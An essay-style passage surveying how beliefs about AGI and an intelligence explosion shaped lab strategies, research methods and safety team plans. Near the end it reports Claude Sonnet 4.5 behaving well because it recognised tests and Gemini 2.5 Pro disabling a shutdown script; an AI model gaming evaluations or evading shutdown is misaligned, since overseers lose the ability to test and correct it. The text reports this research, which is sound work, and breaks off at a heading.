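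Wang has pursued AGI for decades without expecting a singularity. NARS, the reasoning system Wang has spent that time developing, is based on a definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. Wang, Liu and Dougherty argued in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018) that an AGI could follow the same laws of thought as people without being better than them at every task, because its body and experience would be different. They also argued that nobody could build an AGI without understanding how intelligence works, so its behaviour would remain understandable in principle.

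In 2008, after Yudkowsky had stopped trying to build AGI, his Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company Novamente jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Goertzel became the institute's director of research that year, but OpenCog was the only research he directed there. He gave up the title after new leaders decided that the project was outside the institute's focus.

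The disagreement became public in October 2010, when Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), which IEET, a technology ethics institute, also posted. By the "Scary Idea" he meant the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably cause human extinction. He could not find a clear argument for it, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

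1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a sudden takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI was provably safe at the start, such a takeoff would probably end in disaster.

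Goertzel found the first premise plausible but not certain. He doubted the second because human values have already changed a great deal and take many forms. On the third, he thought progress would be gradual, and a takeoff very unlikely, until an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person. He thought nobody could yet estimate the probability in the fourth, which would depend on features of AGI that researchers had not discovered.

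Goertzel also doubted that an AGI could be proved safe. A proof about an abstract computer applies to a real one only if current physics is correct, and nobody knew how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power. He suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable.

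Goertzel proposed instead to build simple AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics and intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He thought delay was dangerous too, because AGI could cure diseases and protect people from other inventions.

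Goertzel's objections to safety proofs have held up better than his reassurance about takeoff. As he expected, today's frontier systems are large, partly unpredictable and not proven safe, and researchers learn much of what they know about alignment by studying them. But his plan depends on people noticing when they should stop and being able to make everyone else stop too. He thought humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress, which makes his plan's option to pause hard to believe.

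This dispute is unusually clear evidence that beliefs about takeoff and control can determine a method. Goertzel wrote that the Singularity Institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work because of the Scary Idea. The dispute was not about belief in a singularity itself. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began a later exchange, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, by listing what they agreed on, including that people could improve themselves by merging with technology and that humanity was on a risky course.

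### DeepMind

Shane Legg, who cofounded DeepMind, had worked at one of Goertzel's earlier companies and suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to him. Legg has said that around 2001, after reading one of Kurzweil's books, he began to expect AGI within a few decades. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that his forecast for human-level AI was unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. In an interview that year he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

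In 2008, before DeepMind existed, Legg gave his reasons for building AGI anyway in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He thought it was risky to solve the safety problem completely before starting to build, because someone without a concrete design would probably overlook important things. He also thought that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that did the safety work first would probably not be the first to build one. Another reader replied that there was no point in building AGI sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome.

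In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. That year Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference the Singularity Institute had set up to spread ideas about the singularity. There they made contact with Peter Thiel, an investor who had supported the institute since at least 2006 and who became one of DeepMind's first major backers. The institute had stopped trying to build AGI itself, but its conference helped DeepMind, one of the most successful attempts to build it, find funding.

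Legg's earlier theoretical work also fits DeepMind's first research. With Marcus Hutter, he had defined the intelligence of an agent *π* as ϒ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*). The sum covers every computable environment *μ*. *V* is the agent's expected reward there, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit description counts twice as much as one with an 11-bit description. Nobody can calculate the full sum, but it suggests testing one learning method on many different tasks. In 2013 DeepMind applied a single method to seven Atari video games, without adjusting it for each, and beat earlier programs on six. However, the definition does not require an intelligence explosion, and Wang could have approved of the goal while doubting that one would follow.

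DeepMind included safety in its plans but did not put it before building. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders got Google to promise a board to oversee ethics and safety. In 2020 Legg, two DeepMind colleagues and Stuart Armstrong, a research associate at MIRI, published safety research on how an AI that is still learning its goals might manipulate the learning process. MIRI included this work among the year's highlights. The two organisations could collaborate on the problem even though they disagreed about whether to build AGI before solving it.

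The evidence that belief mattered is stronger for DeepMind's founding than for its later decisions. Legg held his views when AGI had little academic standing and no obvious market. Google's money and commercial interests could also explain almost anything the company did after 2014.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founders started it because they feared someone else would build AGI badly. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In June he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". OpenAI opened in December as a nonprofit. The emails became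 public through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

These emails were written before the decision, so they are better evidence of the belief than a speech given after the company had succeeded. But Musk was a wealthy potential backer who already feared Google's lead in AI, so Altman had a reason to emphasise that danger when writing to him. The blog post reduces this doubt because Altman published it before proposing the laboratory to Musk.

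In another email, from January 2016, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, discussed an article about what could happen if takeoff was sudden and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. Publishing everything would then help an unscrupulous group with enough computers to build unsafe AI. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, but that sharing its work was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. A belief about takeoff and an ordinary business interest both influenced OpenAI's policy on openness.

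In 2021 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The company describes its position as a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others, and that researchers need access to the most capable models to study their dangers.

That second argument depends on a technical view that Dario Amodei held long before he had a company to defend. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records an October 2013 meeting at which he and Jacob Steinhardt questioned MIRI's leaders. Amodei asked why safety had to shape a system from its lowest level. He doubted that a learned vision system whose inner workings nobody understood would necessarily make an AI dangerous. Steinhardt thought more safety research would let engineers add safety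 later in development.

Yudkowsky would accept a learned vision system as a component. He worried about parts that choose actions or rewrite the AI, and doubted that anyone could add safety to a finished system built without it. He argued that if an AI passes a thousand tests, people can trust it on the next one only if conditions stay the same, and that becoming superintelligent would change many conditions at once. Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, which was very different from what MIRI would build.

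Amodei and Yudkowsky both took the possibility of superhuman AI seriously. Anyone who agreed with Amodei in 2013 could hope to make powerful learning systems safe by studying them, while anyone who agreed with Yudkowsky would expect that work to fail when it mattered most.

### Whether careful builders feed a race

Those who argue for building AGI before anyone else assume that it will arrive anyway. Critics reply that every careful group that joins the race makes AGI more likely to arrive and leaves everyone less time for safety. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to gain the advantage of being first. They suggest adding a "competition explosion" to arguments for the singularity, as a third mechanism alongside Chalmers's intelligence and speed explosions.

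The history gives the critics a good deal of support. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly in response to Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Even warnings about AI seem to have contributed. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", because he had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but the contact with Thiel supports his claim about DeepMind.

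The disagreement depends on how competition affects the risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a careless lab will certainly build AGI, with a 30 percent chance of disaster. A careful lab, whose AGI would carry a 10 percent chance of disaster, enters and has an even chance of finishing first. The overall risk falls to 20 percent. But if competition makes both labs hurry and adds 10 percentage points to the risk from each, the overall risk returns to 30 percent. If competition adds more than that, entering increases the risk. Entering also looks much worse if the careless lab might never have succeeded without a rival to imitate.

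Founders usually reply that they can influence their competitors for the better. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar frameworks. Anthropic had also trained a version of Claude by 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

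These are real concessions, but they did not stop the race. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and what was already public. OpenAI's promise applies only if OpenAI agrees that a rival is careful and close enough to success. The founders' best defence is that Google and others had commercial reasons to pursue powerful AI regardless. Nobody can tell how much later today's systems would have arrived without OpenAI or Anthropic, so the history cannot show whether their entry raised or lowered the risk.

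Yudkowsky rejects the comparison with rivals. He once used the same argument for going at full speed, but came to think that it made researchers fear losing to a competitor more than making a fatal mistake. He wrote that he "was not being graded on a curve", so even the most careful project could kill everyone. This objection is strong if every available project would almost certainly fail, but if the projects differ in risk, as in the example, it matters a great deal which one finishes first.

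### Similar expectations and opposite policies

All these founders except Wang took seriously the prospect of AI far more capable than people. They chose different policies because they disagreed about other things.

| Organisation or researcher | Belief that guided the policy | Policy on building AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | More intelligent minds will be more moral | Build it as fast as possible |
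| Singularity Institute, from about 2003 | A superintelligence will not have good goals by default | Work out how to make it safe first |
| Goertzel, 2010 | People will learn about safety by studying early AGI | Build it gradually and openly |
| Wang | AGI will remain understandable in principle | Build it, without expecting a singularity |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | Others will build it anyway | Build it early, with safety research alongside |
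| MIRI, from 2023 | Nobody will solve alignment in time, but governments might act | Stop everyone from building it |

MIRI provides the best comparison because its policy reversed more than once while much else stayed the same. In 2000, 2003 and 2023, Yudkowsky expected that superhuman AI would be built. The first reversal followed a change of mind about the morality of intelligent machines, and the last followed growing pessimism about alignment and new hope for government action.

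Yudkowsky has kept even his wish for minds greater than human. In 2002 he wrote that he would like research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence. More than twenty years later, according to Bourgon, he and Soares wanted humanity to stop trying to align AI for now and instead improve human intelligence, for example by copying minds into computers. The smarter people who resulted would then take on the alignment problem.

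## Choice of technical method among believers and doubters

The frontier labs mostly pursue AGI by training large language models, and they increasingly want these models to do AI research themselves. A smaller number of well-known researchers think that language models lack something essential, and are building alternatives. Whether researchers scale up existing models or look for new ideas is more closely tied to what they think present models can't learn than to how soon they expect AGI.

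### Automated research as a strategy

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has met the first target by its own measurements. The company defines an intern as AI that can handle clearly specified research assignments under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) explains that the 2028 system would also set its own research questions.

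By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. As recently as May, they had run for less time than people worked. But high-level planning still made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

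Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The company published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. No task had reached the top level, where AI needs no human involvement, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent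 of the work.

Claude was rating its own contribution, which is one reason for caution. The scale could also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose AI goes from doing 60 percent of every task to doing 75 percent, and counts as leading a task once it does 70 percent. The share of tasks it leads would jump from zero to 100 percent, although AI does only a quarter more work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data to near full automation by the end of 2027. His forecast depends on AI coming to lead the remaining tasks as quickly as it came to lead the first ones.

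The amount of code is an even weaker measure. Clark reports that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, one participant argued that such an increase might not speed up work tenfold, because a team can test more product ideas at lower cost and still find good ones about as often as before.

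Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can judge what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is closer than writing code to what OpenAI's automated researcher would need to do.

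### Why automation pays with or without an explosion

A lab that puts automation first spends time on tools instead of working directly on AGI. Suppose this takes one year. If AGI needs ten more years of work at today's pace, the lab has nine years left to do ten years' work, so the tools only have to raise the pace by about 11 percent to make up for the lost year. If AGI needs just two more years of work, the tools have to double the pace.

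On this reasoning, a modest speed-up should appeal most to people who think AGI is far away. The AI Futures Project calculated from METR's study that AI had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. A lasting speed-up of that size would make up for the lost year at any lab with more than about two and a half years of work left. But this holds only if AI can help with all the remaining work, which many people with long timelines doubt.

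Strong feedback greatly increases the potential gain. GovAI cites estimates of *r*, the measure of returns to research effort, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and no other bottleneck slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. A three-month lead over a rival would then equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A lab that expects strong feedback therefore has a reason to automate before its competitors, even if its present products suffer.

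Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that self-improvement could also just multiply the pace of progress, or soon fizzle out. He argues that the outcome depends heavily on the generation time, the time one AI system takes to produce an improved successor. If each generation takes three months, there can be only four a year. However large each improvement is, capability can't become infinite by a particular date unless generations rapidly get shorter.

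Growth could still be extremely fast without becoming infinite. In one of Ord's examples, capability *A* grows at the rate *A* log *A*. If it starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, about 170 after two and about 1.1 million after three, but it always remains finite. Labs could therefore have good reason to pursue self-improvement even if the hyperbolic growth that Thorstad criticises never occurs.

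The time needed to produce each new model also affects the choice of method. GovAI notes that training runs can take three months or more, so a lab that wants the fastest possible feedback might repeatedly improve one model after its main training instead of training every successor from scratch.

A lab's decision to automate AI research is weak evidence that its leaders expect an intelligence explosion, because automation is also worth pursuing for more ordinary reasons. AI research is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own work well. The agents that help a lab's researchers can also be sold to other programmers. OpenAI says it wants to make advanced intelligence cheaper, speed up work on alignment and improve defences against dangerous AI, and it adds that these reasons don't make rapid self-improvement a goal.

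### What the doubters think is missing

Yann LeCun considers large language models a dead end and wants to build world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

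LeCun prefers a design called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicted a video of a windblown tree pixel by pixel would have to guess the position of every leaf. A JEPA model converts the video into a more abstract description and predicts only that, so it can ignore unpredictable details. A robot could use such predictions to compare actions before choosing one. In 2025 LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained a JEPA model on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings, and used it to make robot arms pick up and move objects in unfamiliar settings.

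AMI Labs' progress is hard to judge. Tech Times reports that researchers in LeCun's circle released theoretical support for JEPA's training target in May 2026, but that the current models remained brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) describes AMI Labs as highly secretive. Belief in a singularity could affect research by making companies more secretive, but AMI Labs' founder rejects the main path to a singularity, so competition alone may explain the company's secrecy.

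Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, thinks the missing element is learning from experience. Language models learn to predict what people would write, but Sutton argues that an intelligent agent has to learn what its own actions lead to, and keep learning for as long as it operates. In 2022 he and two colleagues published the Alberta Plan, a twelve-step research programme for building such an agent.

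As part of this work, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard deep-learning networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they face a long series of new tasks, and that regularly resetting a few little-used units prevents this. But OaK, the design for a complete agent that Sutton presented in 2025, still depended on a reliable way for deep networks to learn continually.

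The frontier labs have moved part of the way towards Sutton's position. GovAI reports that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from whether their own attempts succeed. Barto co-wrote the GovAI paper, so an expert in reinforcement learning can take an intelligence explosion seriously. Sutton still differs from the labs mainly in insisting that systems should keep learning while in use.

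François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. In 2019 Chollet published ARC, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded Ndea, a company that combines deep learning with program synthesis. In this approach, the computer searches for a short program that explains the examples, and a neural network guides the search.

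ARC has changed as AI has improved. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on the first version using a very large amount of computing power. Chollet and colleagues released a harder version in March 2025 and previewed a third, made of unfamiliar games, that July. These revisions fit Chollet's test for AGI, which is met when nobody can still devise tasks that are easy for people and impossible for AI, though critics could call them moving the goalposts. Chollet is also a longstanding critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) places him among those who expect diminishing returns or more fundamental limits to prevent one.

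All three could be right about what language models lack and still be wrong about the labs' strategy. AI that can do AI research without a model of the physical world, continual learning or efficient generalisation may discover how to add them. But if AI research requires one of these abilities, its automation will stall before it is complete.

Results from 2026 favour the labs on problems where computers or experts can check the answers. Clark's examples include AI contributions to two famous mathematical problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture, which make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat what people have written. There is less evidence for other kinds of work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building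 AI* that much of METR's evidence involved tasks with clear answers. GovAI acknowledges that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and noisier feedback from the real world, which is closer to LeCun's concern.

### Hassabis between the two camps

Demis Hassabis shares some of the doubts about present models but still expects AGI within years. In late 2025 he said AGI would probably need one or two more breakthroughs as significant as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also said Google DeepMind divided its effort about equally between scaling and new ideas. The company develops large language models alongside world models such as Genie, which generates environments that users can explore.

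In May 2026 Hassabis said he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now considered 2029 possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. He said all the leading labs were "quite focused" on self-improvement. He called the progress so far "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers much more productive but AI systems don't yet improve on their own.

His date is close to one Sutton has worked towards. When Sutton joined John Carmack's company Keen Technologies in 2023, the two aimed to build an AGI prototype by 2030. A person who thinks language models are missing something may expect to find it soon.

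Hassabis admitted that he chose some of his language, including the phrase "foothills of the singularity", partly to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. How Google DeepMind divides its effort is therefore better evidence of his beliefs about methods than his public use of the word "singularity".

### Whether AGI should be the goal at all

LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Hassabis disagree about the path to human-level intelligence, but all of them want to reach it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field should give up AGI as its guiding goal. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

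- Researchers who mean different things by AGI appear to agree on a goal.
- Vague goals encourage bad science, because it is unclear what result would count as failure.
- Technical definitions hide judgements about what is valuable. One of their examples is the work on universal intelligence by Legg and Hutter.
- Incentives or luck can make a goal popular without good reasons. The AI industry once bet heavily on expert systems while deep learning suffered decades of neglect.
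- Developers who promise a general system can put off deciding what it is for.
- The field excludes other disciplines and affected communities, and the cost of the largest models shuts out most universities.

Some researchers recommend more specific goals, a greater variety of goals and methods, and a wider range of people choosing them. This could mean dividing computing power more evenly among different approaches instead of devoting most of it to AGI.

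Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers should improve the definition of AGI instead of abandoning it. A group at Google DeepMind, for example, has proposed levels of AGI modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work could avoid some of the traps. But they argue that people embrace AGI largely because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the term now attracts too much hype for a careful definition to fix.

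Another possible reply is that a shared goal hasn't produced a single method, as the projects of LeCun, Sutton and Chollet show. This answers the strongest version of the complaint, but the competing projects have very unequal funding. AMI Labs' $1.03 billion is less than a thousandth of the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing power.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend specificity, variety and inclusion in research goals, but a goal can meet one of these recommendations without meeting the others. OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 is much more specific than "AGI" but does nothing for variety or inclusion. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary even of ARC, which gives AGI a measurable form, because they think it encourages researchers to chase high scores. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human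 beings, which is at least as open to interpretation as AGI.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could add that abandoning the goal of highly general AI would not remove the danger. Governments would still need to know how close companies were to automating AI research, whatever the companies called it. That is a good reason to keep measuring progress towards highly general AI, but the whole research community need not aim for it.

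### Whether the method comes before the timeline

Several researchers' views about methods seem to have shaped their timelines, not the other way round. Hassabis told Axios that his forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* doubts that the gain was so large, but states in advance what evidence about automated research would change the author's forecast.

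Doubts about a method can likewise come from working with it. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was reaching a dead end in his eighth year of studying large language models. LeCun published his plan for world models in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, and Chollet's definition of intelligence is older, so neither can have adopted his position in reaction to the short timelines that became common afterwards.

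Influence also runs in the other direction, most visibly when a company turns a forecast into a deadline. OpenAI's date of March 2028 is both a prediction and a plan, and its staff now organise work around it. Success also affects other people's expectations. METR's findings about automated research at Anthropic led several forecasters to shorten their timelines in November 2026, which gives rival labs another reason to hurry.

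A company that has bought enormous amounts of computing power has a financial interest in believing that this is what AGI needs, while a founder who has raised a billion dollars for an alternative has the opposite interest. LeCun held his opinion before he founded his company, so the investment can't have created it, but it could make that opinion harder to give up.

Chollet's case is a small test of whether timelines affect the choice of method, because his timeline changed while he was working on program synthesis, an alternative to language models. In 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, because newer reasoning models had begun to adapt to problems they had not seen before. He still thought program synthesis was worth pursuing and did not abandon it.

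## How safety research teams changed their plans

Unlike Chollet, who shortened his timeline but kept his method, several AI safety teams have changed their methods. Some published their reasons, so outsiders can check how much those reasons depended on when the teams expected AGI.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The mid-2027 deadline fitted OpenAI's stated belief that superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

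The team planned to leave much of the work to AI. It wanted to build a system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work on aligning more capable systems. This required a training method that would still work when people could no longer judge the AI's answers, and ways to check the trained system's behaviour and internal workings. The team also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

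That December, Burns and colleagues (2023) published the team's best-known result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. People supervising a superhuman AI will be less capable than it is, so the team tested a similar arrangement with two existing models. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled training examples for the far stronger GPT-4. When the training method also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, and much better than its supervisor. The results were weaker when the researchers trained a model to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how companies align their products.

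Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after forming it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the promised 20 percent. Leike did not say that anyone had come to expect superintelligence later. The forecast helped to start the programme, but it didn't keep the team's resources from going to other parts of the company. Leike joined Anthropic later that May to continue similar research.

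### Automated alignment research in 2026

Part of the Superalignment plan has since begun to work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents doing alignment research at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

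Somebody had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so an agent could try a method, look at the score and try again. Alignment researchers often lack this advantage. They would have no score, for example, for a model that successfully hid its goals.

Choosing what to work on has proved harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. With so few pairs, luck could easily move a score by ten percentage points, so 60 percent is hard to tell from guessing but clearly below 77. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

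These results are a problem for anyone who hopes, as Christiano does, that AI will work out how to control superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. People would have little time to review research proposals then, so AI would have to choose between many of them. The experts' labels are also imperfect, as the 77 percent estimate for people suggests, so even a model that matched the labels could pick the wrong research.

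### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering, or explaining everything a neural network does in terms people can understand. The team spent much of 2024 working on a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

When a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Most of these numbers mean nothing to a reader, because each seems to play a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations **x** as a sum:

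**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d** is a fixed pattern the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern in the current text. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild **x** accurately while keeping almost every *f* at zero. Researchers hoped that each pattern would correspond to one readable concept, so that the few active patterns would show which concepts the model was using.

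The team tried to improve accuracy and reduce the number of active patterns. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, doubts that he learned much in the first half of 2024, because a better score did not show whether the tool was useful. A later experiment by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, supports this complaint. They used artificial data made from features they had chosen, so they knew the right answer. Three of the four leading designs they tested accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. This is possible because the wrong features can add up to the right total, just as 4 + 8 gives 12 when the true parts are 5 + 7.

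The DeepMind team then tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how the autoencoders compared with linear probes, which learn a weighted sum of the activations from labelled examples. The hardest part of the test used unfamiliar data, including harmful requests disguised with tricks absent from the training examples, and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

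Smith and colleagues had expected the autoencoders to do well, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental correlations. But the linear probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar data. A detector that used one autoencoder pattern couldn't even fit the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 patterns could, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

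The autoencoders' one benefit was to reveal that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team then removed these differences. But even this advantage may be small. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for accidental patterns and poor data.

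Smith and colleagues found their own result disheartening, but not reason enough on its own to change their plans. They cut back on autoencoder research because other groups had also reported disappointing results when using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour. They kept using autoencoders to explore problems that nobody yet understands.

### Proxy tasks

The team announced a broader change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) give up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal and turn to problems they consider critical for AGI going well. They now judge their progress by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for things researchers want to do with future ones.

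Their main example comes from Anthropic, which tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release and found a rate of zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. The long-term goal is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task was to do this for Sonnet 4.5. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded the model's activations for two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user. When they subtracted the difference between these two sets of activations from the model's activations as it worked, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

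Nanda and colleagues point out that this simple subtraction worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years working on. They also recognise that the subtracted pattern might contain something that makes the model behave badly, in which case the method would have caused part of the 8 percent. They think this unlikely but say researchers have to check for it.

A proxy can also stop tracking the real goal. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss a careful liar. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend asking in advance whether success on the proxy task would change anyone's mind about progress towards the goal. They let researchers follow their curiosity, but aim to check after two weeks whether an idea has led to anything testable.

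They also try the simplest methods first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions, one to finish a set of mathematics problems and one to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

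The team gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that AI has advanced quickly, so models now show behaviour that researchers could once only speculate about. Before 2025, for example, nobody had observed models adapting their behaviour to tests, apart from a few minor cases. The second is the field's disappointing record. Interpretability researchers had made useful discoveries from partial understanding, but near-complete understanding seemed far out of reach. In an interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious version of the field he had once hoped for was probably dead.

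Expected dates for AGI play a smaller part. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, but says it would favour quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away. It especially values work that would be useful in the next two to five years, because it takes seriously the chance that AGI will arrive in that period. It also mentions plausibly short timelines when summing up its case, and admits that someone confident of very long ones would feel less urgency.

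### Anthropic's turn to present problems

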